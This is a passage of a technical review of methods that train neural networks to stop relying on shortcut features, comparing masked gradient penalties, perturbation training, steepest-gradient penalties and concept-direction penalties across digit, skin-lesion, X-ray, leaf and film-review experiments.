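None of this can happen in a linear model. Fel and colleagues prove that in such a model, each of a family of squared penalties equals the squared weight on the feature times a positive constant. The family includes penalties on plain gradients, on integrated gradients, and on the change in output when noise or another example's value replaces the feature. As long as the feature varies in the data, a penalty of zero means that the model does not rely on it. If, in addition, some model with the lowest possible task loss ignores the feature, any λ above zero selects such a model. The gap between attribution and reliance therefore comes from nonlinearity, except for penalties on the loss gradient, which vanish whenever the fit is perfect.

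For nonlinear functions there is a guarantee from a different field, the analysis of computer simulations. Engineers want to know which inputs of a slow simulation they can ignore, and squared derivatives are cheap to compute. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, study the bound

S ≤ C · ν / D

Here ν is the average squared derivative along one input, D is the variance of the output, and S is the share of that variance due to the input, alone or in interaction with others. The constant C depends only on how the input is distributed. For the sum of two independent standard normal variables, C = 1, ν = 1 and D = 2, so the bound is ½, which equals the true share.

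This bound is close to what a developer wants, because ν is a squared-gradient penalty averaged over the whole population. But it fails if the feature's values have a gap. Roustant and colleagues give the example of a feature spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A function can be 0 on the lower interval and 1 on the upper one, so its derivative is zero at every possible data point and no finite C satisfies the bound. A patch that is either present or absent creates the same kind of gap.

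Adding photographs with faded patches would close the gap, but adding only a few doesn't help much. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is about 0.1. If only 1% of the examples fall in the middle third, a criterion that Roustant and colleagues describe puts C between about 1.4 and 11, so the same penalty gives a much weaker guarantee. The bound also assumes that the features are independent, but a shortcut is a problem precisely because it is correlated with the features that matter.

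### Smoothness, and what it costs

Zero gradients at the data points constrain a smooth function more than a jagged one. Suppose the slope along the patch can change by at most M per unit of t and is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. Then the slope is at most M·s at a distance s from the nearer end, and integrating over both halves shows that the output changes by at most M/4. A small M would make the inference safe. But in a ReLU network, the slope jumps where a ReLU switches on or off, so no finite M exists.

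Heo and colleagues study this dependence on smoothness with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that can be updated on data. Their model has two features, the second of which is the shortcut. A length scale controls how quickly the functions vary along each feature, and longer length scales give smoother functions. The inverse squared length scale has a Gamma distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/β, so a small α/β means very smooth functions.

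Differentiation is a linear operation, so a Gaussian process can learn from derivatives as well as from outputs. Heo and colleagues add the observation that the derivative along the shortcut is zero at every training point, which corresponds to a gradient penalty that has worked perfectly. Their theorem says that moving the shortcut by δ still changes the fitted function by at least

(2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

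where Θ means "of the order of". The important factor is α/β. To make the function insensitive to the shortcut away from the training points, one has to make α/β very small, and this smooths the function along the useful feature too.

The theorem is better evidence for how the remaining sensitivity scales with smoothness than for its size on any particular dataset. The constants hidden in Θ depend on the labels, and the proof uses approximations for small δ. The formula is also not a literal lower bound, because if all the training labels are zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere and moving the shortcut does not change its output.

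One could make the function smooth along the shortcut only. A Gaussian process allows this because it can have a separate length scale for each feature. A deep network has no weights that belong to one feature alone, so developers can usually impose only overall smoothness, for example with weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights).

In Heo and colleagues' small example, a network trained with the gradient penalty but no weight decay had a decision boundary that bent between the training points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. A network trained on perturbed inputs had nearly straight boundaries without weight decay.

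### Changing the irrelevant features during training

Perturbation training works with outputs instead of gradients. It changes the marked features of each example by up to κ, keeps the label, and adds the loss on the changed example to the objective. The change can be random noise, the most damaging change that a search finds, or a whole range of changes at once. Interval bound propagation covers a range by computing a lower and an upper limit for every unit in the network. These limits hold for every change in the range, but they become too loose to be useful in large networks.

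For this kind of training, Heo and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much moving the shortcut can change the output:

2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max

Here C is the farthest that an input can be, along the shortcut, from the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. It is unrelated to the constant in the simulation bound. The other two factors are the largest distance from the training points along the shortcut and the largest output. The bound still includes the smoothness factor α/β, but better training can reduce C, so the function doesn't have to be as smooth. The bound doesn't account for small differences among the inputs with low loss. It explains why the method can work, but developers can't use it in practice to check whether the method has worked, because measuring C would require labels for the whole input space.

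The size of the perturbation matters. With f(t) = 3t² − 2t³, changing t from 0 to 0.1 moves the output by only 0.028, which hardly affects the loss, while changing it from 0 to 1 moves the output by 1. For a shortcut that is either present or absent, κ has to cover the whole distance from 0 to 1.

Perturbation training also works less well when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues consider a linear regression with D irrelevant features, all exactly equal to the target, and one relevant feature that equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The fitted weights are 1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature and K/(D + K) for the relevant one. With K = 10, a single irrelevant feature gets 9% of the total weight, but a thousand together get 99%, because the model averages the noisy copies and the noise cancels.

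They present this as a limitation of perturbation and a reason to combine it with a gradient penalty. But in a linear model, adding noise of variance 1 is the same as a squared-gradient penalty with λ = 1, so the proposition also applies to the gradient penalty. If D identical pixels share a total weight W equally, the sum of their squared weights is W²/D. The penalty therefore weakens as D grows, and a developer would have to raise λ in proportion to D to compensate.

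In the linear case, searching for the worst change avoids the problem. If each pixel can change by κ, the worst combination moves the output by κW, however many pixels share the weight. In a deep network, the search may miss the worst combination among thousands of pixels. Heo and colleagues have this difficulty in mind, and it is a better argument for combining the two methods than the proposition itself.

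### Penalising the steepest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it where the gradient is largest. Their penalty is

λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ of size at most ε

The mask m restricts both the change and the gradient to the marked features, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. The penalty now also applies to functions that are flat at the training example but steep nearby.

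The theoretical case for this is simple. If the gradient along the marked features is at most δ everywhere within a distance ε, then changing those features by up to ε changes the output by at most δ·ε, because the average slope along a line can't exceed the largest slope on it. Ghitu and colleagues use a Taylor expansion instead and get the looser bound δε(1 + ε/2). They assume in one step that a limit on the slope also limits how fast the slope changes, which is false in general. For example, sin(100t)/100 never has a slope above 1, but its slope changes at a rate of up to 100. Their bound still holds, because the simpler argument proves a tighter one.

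For small changes, the gradient can be a much stronger signal than the output. For f(t) = 3t² − 2t³, the steepest slope within 0.1 of t = 0 is 0.54, while the output changes by 0.028. But the two-unit ReLU function is flat up to t = ¼, so neither method affects it until the allowed change exceeds ¼. A guarantee about adding a whole patch to a photograph requires an ε as large as the patch.

The arguments that this method is better in principle than perturbation training are weaker. Perturbation training acts on the output at the changed input, which includes Taylor terms of every order, although Ghitu and colleagues say that it leaves out the higher-order ones. For a linear model with k irrelevant features, they also derive a bound on the weights that is worse by a factor of √k for perturbation training, because they bound each weight separately. The √k disappears when the worst joint change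 is bounded instead, since this directly limits the length of the weight vector. Any advantage over perturbation training must come from how training goes in practice.

Finding the exact maximum is intractable in a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues propose taking the largest of several random samples, searching with gradient steps, or using interval bounds. Sampling and gradient steps can miss the maximum, so a low value from either doesn't prove that the gradient is small throughout the neighbourhood. Interval bounds can prove it, but they are loose in deep networks. In a ReLU network, the gradient of a logit is also constant between gate switches, so the gradient search has no direction to follow. Passing the output through softmax or using a smooth activation function avoids this problem.

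Anyone implementing the method should start from the objective above, not from the formulas that the paper prints for the three approximations. Those formulas measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example, a distance that is always zero in a linear model, however heavily the model relies on the shortcut.

### How a penalty can fall for other reasons

Even when the gradient is small over a whole neighbourhood, this is evidence only about the features inside the mask. Suppose a linear model has a marked shortcut and an unmarked feature that always equals it in the training data. Moving all the weight from the shortcut to the unmarked feature brings the penalty to zero without changing any prediction on that data. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when several shortcuts exist, reducing reliance on some can increase reliance on the others. They regard this as a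 problem with finding the shortcuts and making the masks. It is reasonable to treat that as a separate problem, but it means that the penalty can't detect shortcuts the masks leave out.

Some shortcuts can't be marked as particular pixels or words. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026), which concerns software that grades language learners' speech, points out that gradient penalties need the shortcut to be an explicit input to the model. The length of an answer, for example, may affect the grade even if no single input records it, because the network can compute the length from the inputs together.

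A penalty can also fall because the network has become less sensitive to everything, for example by shrinking all its logits. The task loss limits this but does not fully prevent it. On a version of the decoy digits, Heo and colleagues found that the gradient penalty gave far smaller gradients inside the mask than perturbation training did (a median of 0.0023 against 6.7), but a larger ratio of gradients inside the mask to those outside it (0.26 against 0.05). On the skin-lesion data, Ghitu and colleagues found that the gradient penalty had made the network insensitive to both marked and unmarked regions. The ratio is therefore more informative than the penalty alone, although it is still a local measure.

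Weight decay may account for some or most of a network's insensitivity to the marked features. Heo and colleagues derive a bound for two-layer ReLU networks whose gradients along those features are zero at the training points. It shows that a change in the features can alter the output by at most an amount proportional to the sum of the squared weights. But a ReLU never enlarges a change in its input, so a bound of this form holds for every two-layer ReLU network, penalised or not, and the protection it gives comes from small weights.

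The gradient penalty and weight decay can also complement each other. The gradient penalty discourages the network from using the patch directly, and weight decay discourages it from using the two-unit function that is flat at both ends instead. A network that uses the patch directly, through one hidden unit with both weights equal to 1, has a sum of squared weights of 2. The two-unit function needs a sum of at least 8, leaving out the biases.

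Ghitu and colleagues discovered the role of weight decay by accident. They removed a growing share of the masks with every other setting fixed, and the accuracy on the worst group hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. Changing the weight decay had a much larger effect on the decoy digits. They suspect that in many earlier studies weight decay was either the main cause of the improvement or necessary for it. Their version with interval bounds was an exception, since it needed no weight decay and failed only when all the masks were removed. An experiment on an attribution prior therefore needs a control network with the same weight decay and no masks, and the developer should tune the weight decay separately for each network.

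Training can also change a network's explanations without changing its predictions, so a cleaner heat map is not evidence that the network's reliance on its input features has changed.

### What counts as evidence of reliance

The direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. Fel and colleagues do this for a model that tells land birds from waterbirds and was trained only on photographs of land birds on land and waterbirds on water. Each of the 256 test birds appears once on land and once on water, so a difference in accuracy between the backgrounds can't come from some birds being easier to recognise.

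Painting over a patch in a real photograph leaves an edge or an unusual texture, and the network may react to that. In another experiment, on objects in photographs, Fel and colleagues mask the region of interest and also mask an area of the same size elsewhere in the image. Only the difference between the two effects can be attributed to the region. For a pasted patch, a suitable control would be a skin-coloured piece of the same shape.

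The test change should also differ from the changes used in training. A network that has learnt to ignore noise in the marked pixels may still change its output when the patch disappears. Heo and colleagues replaced the patches on benign photographs with their average colour, so that they looked like skin. Two networks had almost the same worst-group accuracy, but on these photographs the one trained with a search for the worst change lost about 37 percentage points, while the one trained with interval bounds lost about 17. The results varied widely between runs.

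Testing whether a model uses the patch requires adding it to images as well as removing it. The function c + (1 − c)(p − c)² gives a benign lesion a score of 1 with or without the patch, so painting over the patch doesn't change the score. But pasting a patch onto a malignant lesion raises the score from 0 to 1, which shows that the function does use the patch.

When editing the feature is impractical, accuracy can serve as evidence of whether the model uses it, but only on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The same function correctly classifies all three groups in the skin-lesion data, for a worst-group accuracy of 100%, but misclassifies every malignant lesion with a patch, a group the data doesn't include.

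## Experiments in which irrelevant features are marked

When researchers know the shortcut, they can mask it in the training data and test the network on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong answer. The results depend heavily on how much of the input the shortcut covers and on which network is used for comparison.

### Decoy digits and other small datasets

The usual benchmark is decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made by placing a 4-by-4-pixel grey square in a random corner of each handwritten-digit image. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images, from white (255) for a 0 to nearly black (30) for a 9, but is random in the test images. Their small network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary digits but only 55% on decoy digits, where its training accuracy was 99.6%.

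Masking the squares in all the training images brought test accuracy back to about 96%. All the networks had the same weak weight decay, so the masks must account for the difference. The task is easy for a penalty, though, because the square covers only 2% of the image and is separate from the digit.

Their joined flower and cancer records allow a more direct test of reliance on the flower features. Deleting those features lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 11 percentage points, but networks trained with them masked had almost the same accuracy with and without them, averaged over 350 random splits of the 100 records.

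Ross and colleagues used their toy images to measure how many masks a penalty needs. Each image has 5 by 5 coloured pixels, and two rules separate the classes equally well: whether the four corners have the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Ordinary networks always learnt the corner rule. Masking the corners made them switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data. When every batch included some masked images, 50 masks were enough. With random batches of 256, about half would contain none of those 50 masked images, so the penalty would be absent from those steps.

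Masks can also reduce the amount of training data needed. When every pixel except the corners was masked, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Masking only the corners had the opposite effect when the training set was small, probably because the remaining rule is harder to learn.

### Finding models that use other features

All of this requires someone to know the shortcut. Ross and colleagues also proposed a search that needs no annotations:

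1. Train an ordinary network.
2. In each training example, mark the features whose input gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one.
3. Train a new network with the squared-gradient penalty on the marked features.
4. Add the features with the largest gradients in the new network to the marks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then inspects the networks and picks the one whose explanations make the most sense. On the toy images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither and did no better than guessing. On decoy digits, the second network already matched the accuracy achieved on ordinary digits, although nobody had marked the squares. Later networks sometimes used the squares again. On the flower and cancer records, the first network relied on the flower data, and its successors had lower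 training accuracy but higher test accuracy. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from one network to the next, but test accuracy was unstable.

The search works well here because ordinary training leads to the shortcut first. If the first skin-lesion network relied on the lesion instead, the search would mark the lesion as irrelevant and push the next network towards the patch. The order of the networks therefore doesn't show which one is right, and an expert still has to recognise from the gradient maps when a network relies on the wrong features.

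### Contextual decomposition, plain gradients and expected gradients

Rieger and colleagues compared three kinds of penalty, and the ranking changed with the dataset. The digit results are averages over thirty runs and the skin-lesion results over three.

| Penalty | Decoy digits, accuracy | Coloured digits, accuracy | Lesions without patches, AUC | All lesions, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 0.2% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
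| Squared gradients | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Expected gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% | not run | not run |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.2% | 31.0% | 0.89 | 0.94 |

On decoy digits, all three penalties solved the problem, and the differences between them are about as large as the variation between runs.

In the coloured-digit experiment, each class has its own colour during training, and the test images have inverted colours. The colour shortcut is in the same pixels as the digit, so no mask can cover one without the other. Contextual decomposition can measure what a single pixel contributes in isolation. Because one pixel has a colour but no shape, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels but not those of groups. An input gradient can't separate colour from shape in this way, because it measures a pixel's effect with all the other pixels in place.

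The 10% for expected gradients is no better than guessing, and the networks reached it only when the penalty was strong enough to make them give the same answer to every image. On the advice of Erion and colleagues, Rieger's group also tried penalising the variance between the attributions of the red, green and blue channels, but this worked no better. It may have failed because the penalty also acts against a network that ignores colour. A red pixel differs from a black reference only in the red channel. If a network uses only brightness, it has the same gradient g in all three channels, so its attributions for this pixel are (g, 0, 0), and their variance is zero only if g is zero. Equalising the plain gradients of the three channels would avoid this problem.

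The skin-lesion figures are weak evidence about whether a network relies on the patches. Relying on them does not lower its score on a test set without patched images, and raises its score when all the images are included, because every patched lesion is benign. Leaving the patched photographs out of training, the simplest alternative, gave AUCs of 0.88 and 0.93, only 0.01 below contextual decomposition. The gradient penalty clearly did harm in this experiment, but memory limits left little room to tune it.

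### Chest X-rays with a changed correlation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested masks on two medical tasks with an 18-layer ResNet. The first was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two imaging centres. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre, and in testing, 90% came from the other. The second was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back. The masks marked the relevant region, and the penalties applied to everything outside it.

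They compared the penalty of Ross and colleagues with four other ways to use the masks:

- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits.
- Activation matching compares each image with a copy whose pixels outside the relevant region are shuffled, and penalises the distance between the two sets of hidden activations.
- Adversarial matching trains a second network to tell those activations apart and trains the main network to prevent this.
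- Shuffled training uses only the shuffled copies.

The table gives averages over ten runs. Overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how well the pixels with the highest integrated-gradients attributions match the relevant region.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Squared-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
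| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Activation matching | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

An AUC of 0.20 means that the network ranked the healthy patient as the sicker one in 80% of pairs, presumably because it had learnt to recognise the view. Several ways of using the masks raised the AUC, but the squared-gradient penalty did not. When the data had no such correlation, ordinary training reached 0.93 on hearts and 0.76 on pneumonia, so none of the methods fully corrected for it.

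The squared-gradient penalty may have failed because of the value of λ. Viviano and colleagues searched between 0.0001 and 10 and ended up using 0.0001 for both tasks, whereas Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000. But the penalty didn't help in a smaller follow-up with λ = 1 either, where the AUCs were 0.59 on hearts and 0.36 on pneumonia, compared with 0.64 and 0.37 for ordinary training.

Better predictions did not come with better heat maps. Activation matching raised the AUC on pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, while the heat maps' overlap with the relevant region fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask's overlap on pneumonia was among the best, but its predictions were no better than chance. Across all the runs, overlap and AUC were related on artificial images with a shortcut in one corner, but not on the X-rays. Viviano and colleagues concluded that heat maps are an unreliable way to tell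 whether a network will work on new data.

One likely reason is that the difference between two imaging centres extends beyond one part of the picture. If a machine changes the contrast everywhere, the shortcut is also present inside the lungs, where no penalty applies. High attributions outside the lungs may also be less harmful than they look. A network trained only on shuffled copies can't learn to use the position of a shoulder, but its filters may still respond to similar textures there.

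The study also shows the importance of the validation data. Viviano and colleagues chose λ using images in which the correlation was reversed, as in the test set. When the validation images instead had the same correlation as the training images, an ordinary network scored 0.96 on hearts in validation but 0.64 in the test, so the validation score did not reveal the poor test performance. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ until the task loss and the penalty are about equally large, and found that missing this point by a factor of ten made little difference. This rule does not require examples in which the shortcut fails, but it also does not show whether the penalty has worked.

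### Penalties combined with perturbations

Heo and colleagues made the decoy digits much harder by making the decoy fill half of the picture and swapping the two halves at random. They also used the skin-lesion data and photographs of plant leaves, in which ordinary networks tend to judge disease by the background. For the leaf test, they replaced the background with an average colour. The table shows worst-group accuracy over three runs, where the groups are the ten digits, the two leaf classes and the three kinds of skin photograph.

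| Training | Half-image decoys | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Squared-gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Contextual decomposition | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise in the masked region | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Search for the worst change | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Search plus gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
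| Interval bounds plus gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

The combined methods did far better on the decoys than either part alone. The gradient penalty had reduced sensitivity everywhere, including in the digit, while perturbation had left much of the sensitivity to the decoy. The combination worked well only when both parts were reasonably strong. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.0001 lowered worst-group accuracy from 95.8% to 57.2%, and reducing the perturbation size to 0.0001 lowered it to 40.1%. On the real photographs, combining the methods gained at most about 6 percentage points, and on leaves the search did slightly better without the penalty. Training with both the search and the penalty took 7.0 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for the penalty alone.

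The decoy figure of 46.2% for the gradient penalty is uncertain, because a separate table reports worst-group accuracies between 21.5% and 36.2% for this method across six values of λ. One row of that table repeats the main table's figures for a different method, so at least one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

On skin lesions, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy, but this may be only because the network answered "benign" more often. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 67.1% on benign lesions without a patch but fell from 79.6% to 63.2% on malignant lesions, which also had no patches. The average of the two groups fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. When the search was combined with the penalty, this average rose to 70.0%, so that improvement was not just a change in how often the network answered "benign".

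Deleting the leaf background does not show whether a network can cope with a different background, so Heo and colleagues also added noise to the background. Under the strongest noise, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% with ordinary training, 34.8% with the gradient penalty and 50.8% with the search and the penalty combined.

Contextual decomposition did best on skin-lesion photographs in Rieger and colleagues' experiments. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, it did no better than the gradient penalty on the same photographs and failed on the decoys. Heo and colleagues suspect that part of the difference arises because they trained small networks from scratch, whereas Rieger and colleagues used a pretrained VGG-16. The ranking of methods on one network and dataset is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another.

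### A broader comparison from 2025

Ghitu and colleagues compared eight training methods on six datasets. Three of the methods are versions of their penalty on the steepest nearby gradient. They reused the small squares from the original decoy digits and made a similar dataset from skin images, with a coloured patch in one corner. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation across runs.

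| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 22.4 ± 1.7% | 48.4 ± 0.0% | 51.7 ± 3.1% | 52.5 ± 10.0% |
| Squared-gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9% | 68.3 ± 8.8% | 63.0 ± 4.1% | 64.8 ± 20.6% |
| Interval perturbation plus penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9% | 70.1 ± 5.6% | 70.9 ± 2.1% | 76.0 ± 5.1% |
| Steepest gradient, random samples | 88.9 ± 1.4% | 69.5 ± 0.4% | 78.2 ± 4.5% | 66.5 ± 29.2% |
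| Steepest gradient, search | 89.5 ± 1.2% | 70.5 ± 1.3% | 66.7 ± 1.9% | 79.2 ± 5.7% |
| Steepest gradient, interval bounds | 94.7 ± 0.4% | 78.1 ± 4.9% | 71.5 ± 9.2% | 82.3 ± 1.1% |

The plain gradient penalty helped on every dataset, but on skin lesions it lowered the average accuracy over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. All three neighbourhood versions raised that average to between 85% and 87%. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image also raised it, to 86.2%, but worst-group accuracy was only 64.6%.

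The worst-group figures may overstate how safe a single trained network would be. On leaves, the version with random samples has an average accuracy of 67.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Within a single run, the worst group can't do better than the average, so averaging the worst group's accuracy from each run could not produce so large a spread with a mean gap of less than one point. The figures fit better if Ghitu and colleagues averaged each group over the runs first and then took the lower value. In that case, individual runs may have done very badly on one class or the other. The same pattern appears for the gradient penalty on decoy skin images.

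Another comparison used Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with marked relevant and irrelevant regions. Its usual measure, relative core sensitivity, has a maximum of 100 and is higher when noise in the relevant region harms accuracy more than noise in the irrelevant region does. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the gradient penalty raised this measure from 48.5 to 51.6 and lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%. The steepest-gradient search raised it to 68.5 with no loss of accuracy. Heo and colleagues had earlier reported that the gradient penalty raised it by a similarly small amount, from 47.9 to 52.5, but lowered accuracy more, from 96.4% to 88.3%.

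The version with interval bounds did best on three of the four datasets in the table, but its accuracy fell quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, probably partly because interval bounds are loose in larger networks. The versions with random samples or a search were less affected by extra layers, and in some cases their worst-group accuracy was 40 points higher than the gradient penalty's.

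### How much weight decay explains

Weight decay may account for nearly all of the gain from 22.4% to 85.4% on decoy digits. The network with the gradient penalty also had carefully tuned weight decay, while the comparison network had no regularisation at all. When Ghitu and colleagues kept the weight decay fixed, removing the masks hardly mattered.

Accuracy on decoy skin images fell slightly as masks became scarcer, so the masks helped somewhat there. The original experiment by Ross and colleagues is less open to this objection because their ordinary and penalised networks had the same weight decay. It seems safe to conclude that a masked gradient penalty can remove a small, separate shortcut, but Ghitu and colleagues' large gain is poor evidence of how much the penalty contributes.

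### Few masks and wrong masks

In the main experiment on scarce masks, Ghitu and colleagues reduced the weight decay in proportion to the share of masks. The gradient penalty's worst-group accuracy fell rapidly as masks were removed. Because the weight decay changed along with the masks, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the masks, although they present it as doing so. The test with fixed weight decay suggests that the reduction in weight decay caused much of the fall.

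The evidence for the interval-bound version is cleaner, because on decoy digits it needed no weight decay and failed only when it had no masks. When training data and masks were reduced together, it lost less than 10 points on both decoy datasets. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that masks on 20% of the training examples can be enough.

They also damaged the masks in four ways while training with the steepest-gradient penalty:

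- Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because the penalty then also suppressed relevant features.
- Shifting them slightly, so that they covered only part of the shortcut, lowered accuracy, especially on decoy skin images, where the masks are large.
- Placing them far from the shortcut also lowered accuracy.
- Shrinking them had little effect.

Shrinking the masks had surprisingly little effect, given that a linear model would just move its weight to the uncovered part of the shortcut. Developers probably can't count on the effect being so small in other networks. Ghitu and colleagues recommend working on accurate masks rather than on more of them. For a skin-lesion classifier, a mask that misses the edge of a patch would then be better than one that spills over onto the lesion.

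### Text and transformers

For text, Ghitu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained transformer, on film reviews. They put the word "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. Because a word can't be changed by a small amount, they penalised the gradient with respect to its embedding. The neighbourhood versions replaced marked words with other words from a list of known shortcuts.

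Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 50.0% and a worst-group accuracy of 0.1%. The gradient penalty raised these to 71.4% and 64.7%, and the steepest-gradient search raised them to 86.8% and 83.0%. The standard deviations of the worst-group figures were about 20 and 12 points, so neither method is reliable from run to run yet.

Rieger and colleagues had earlier added shortcut words to short film reviews and trained an LSTM on them. Penalising the contextual decomposition of the added words raised test accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4% when the words were "text" and "video", and from 57.8% to 68.2% when they were "the" and "a". In another version, "he" and "she" indicated the label in about 2% of the sentences, and the penalty raised accuracy on sentences with these pronouns from 64.2% to 78.0%. They did not test a gradient penalty on text, so these results don't show which method works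 better there.

Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer vision transformer on their half-image decoys. Penalizing its attention maps left worst-group accuracy at 8.1%, the same as without masks. Searching for the worst change raised it to 37.4%. Adding the attention penalty to the search gave 39.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. The network is too small to show how these methods would work in current vision transformers.

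Other researchers mark relevant regions and use explanations that need no input gradients. *Divisive Decisions* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) uses class activation maps, which weight a network's last feature maps by their importance for one class. Earlier methods trained the correct class's map to match regions marked by people. *Divisive Decisions* instead trains the difference between the two classes' maps to match those regions. This raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from 0.602 to 0.651 but slightly lowered it for chest X-rays, from 0.866 to 0.857. All the networks in this comparison used human annotations, so it can't show whether the annotations helped.

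Among the studies compared here, only Rieger and colleagues used expected gradients to penalise a known shortcut, and only on two sets of digits. The penalty worked when the shortcut was a small grey square and failed when it was colour. The most similar method in the other experiments is a penalty on integrated gradients, which Heo and colleagues tested on half-image decoys. They reported a worst-group accuracy of 17.6% for it, compared with 46.2% for plain gradients. Combining the integrated-gradients penalty with the search raised its accuracy to 62.1%. Expected gradients might do better because it uses many references, but nobody in these studies tested it on half-image decoys, skin lesions, X-rays, leaves or text.

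### Results side by side

For each experiment, the table compares ordinary training, the squared-gradient penalty and the best other use of the masks. Figures from different rows are not directly comparable because the networks, test sets and amounts of tuning differ.

| Study and data | Measure | No masks | Squared-gradient penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, decoy digits | Accuracy | 55% | about 96% | none tested |
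| Rieger and colleagues, decoy digits | Accuracy | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8%, expected gradients |
| Rieger and colleagues, coloured digits | Accuracy | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.0%, contextual decomposition |
| Rieger and colleagues, lesions without patches | AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89, contextual decomposition |
| Viviano and colleagues, enlarged hearts | AUC | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.77, shuffled training |
| Viviano and colleagues, pneumonia | AUC | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.68, activation matching |
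| Heo and colleagues, half-image decoys | Worst group | 10.5% | 46.2% | 95.8%, search plus penalty |
| Heo and colleagues, leaves | Worst group | 54.8% | 68.2% | 80.1%, interval bounds plus penalty |
| Heo and colleagues, skin lesions | Worst group | 55.9% | 60.2% | 67.5%, search plus penalty |
| Ghitu and colleagues, decoy digits | Worst group | 22.4% | 85.4% | 94.7%, steepest gradient with interval bounds |
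| Ghitu and colleagues, skin lesions | Worst group | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2%, steepest gradient with random samples |
| Ghitu and colleagues, film reviews | Worst group | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0%, steepest gradient with search |

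## Penalties on concepts inside the network

A mask can only isolate a shortcut that occupies particular pixels or words. The grey square in a decoy digit occupies its own pixels, but the colour of a coloured digit shares its pixels with the shape, and an X-ray machine's contrast affects the whole picture. A background occupies different pixels in every photograph, so someone has to outline it each time. A flattering tone can come from a combination of words that are not flattering individually.

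Trained networks often represent a concept by shifting the hidden activations in much the same direction wherever the concept occurs. A penalty can act on that direction instead of on pixels or words.

### A direction in place of a mask

The developer chooses a layer and splits the network there. The lower part, the encoder, turns an input into a list of activations z. The upper part, the readout, turns z into a score s(z), such as the logit of one class. The developer then averages the activations of examples with the unwanted concept, does the same for examples without it, and takes the difference:

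v = δ / ‖δ‖, where δ = (mean z with the concept) − (mean z without it)

Dividing by the length ‖δ‖ makes v a unit vector. The coordinate a = z·v measures how strongly the concept is present in an example. This requires one yes-or-no label per example but no outlines.

Ideally the two groups differ only in the concept. In the skin-lesion data, every patched lesion is benign, so a comparison of all patched photographs with all unpatched ones would confuse the patch with signs of a benign lesion. Comparing only photographs of benign lesions, with and without a patch, avoids this.

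Fel and colleagues penalise the average of ν², where ν is an attribution of the score to the direction v. Three of their choices for ν correspond to methods for input features:

| Attribution | ν for one example |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s(z)·v |
| Gradient times input | a · (∇s(z)·v) |
| Integrated gradients | a · ∫₀¹ ∇s(z₀ + αa·v)·v dα |

Here z₀ = z − a·v is the activation with the concept's coordinate set to zero. As with input features, the gradient and gradient times input can both be zero where the readout saturates.

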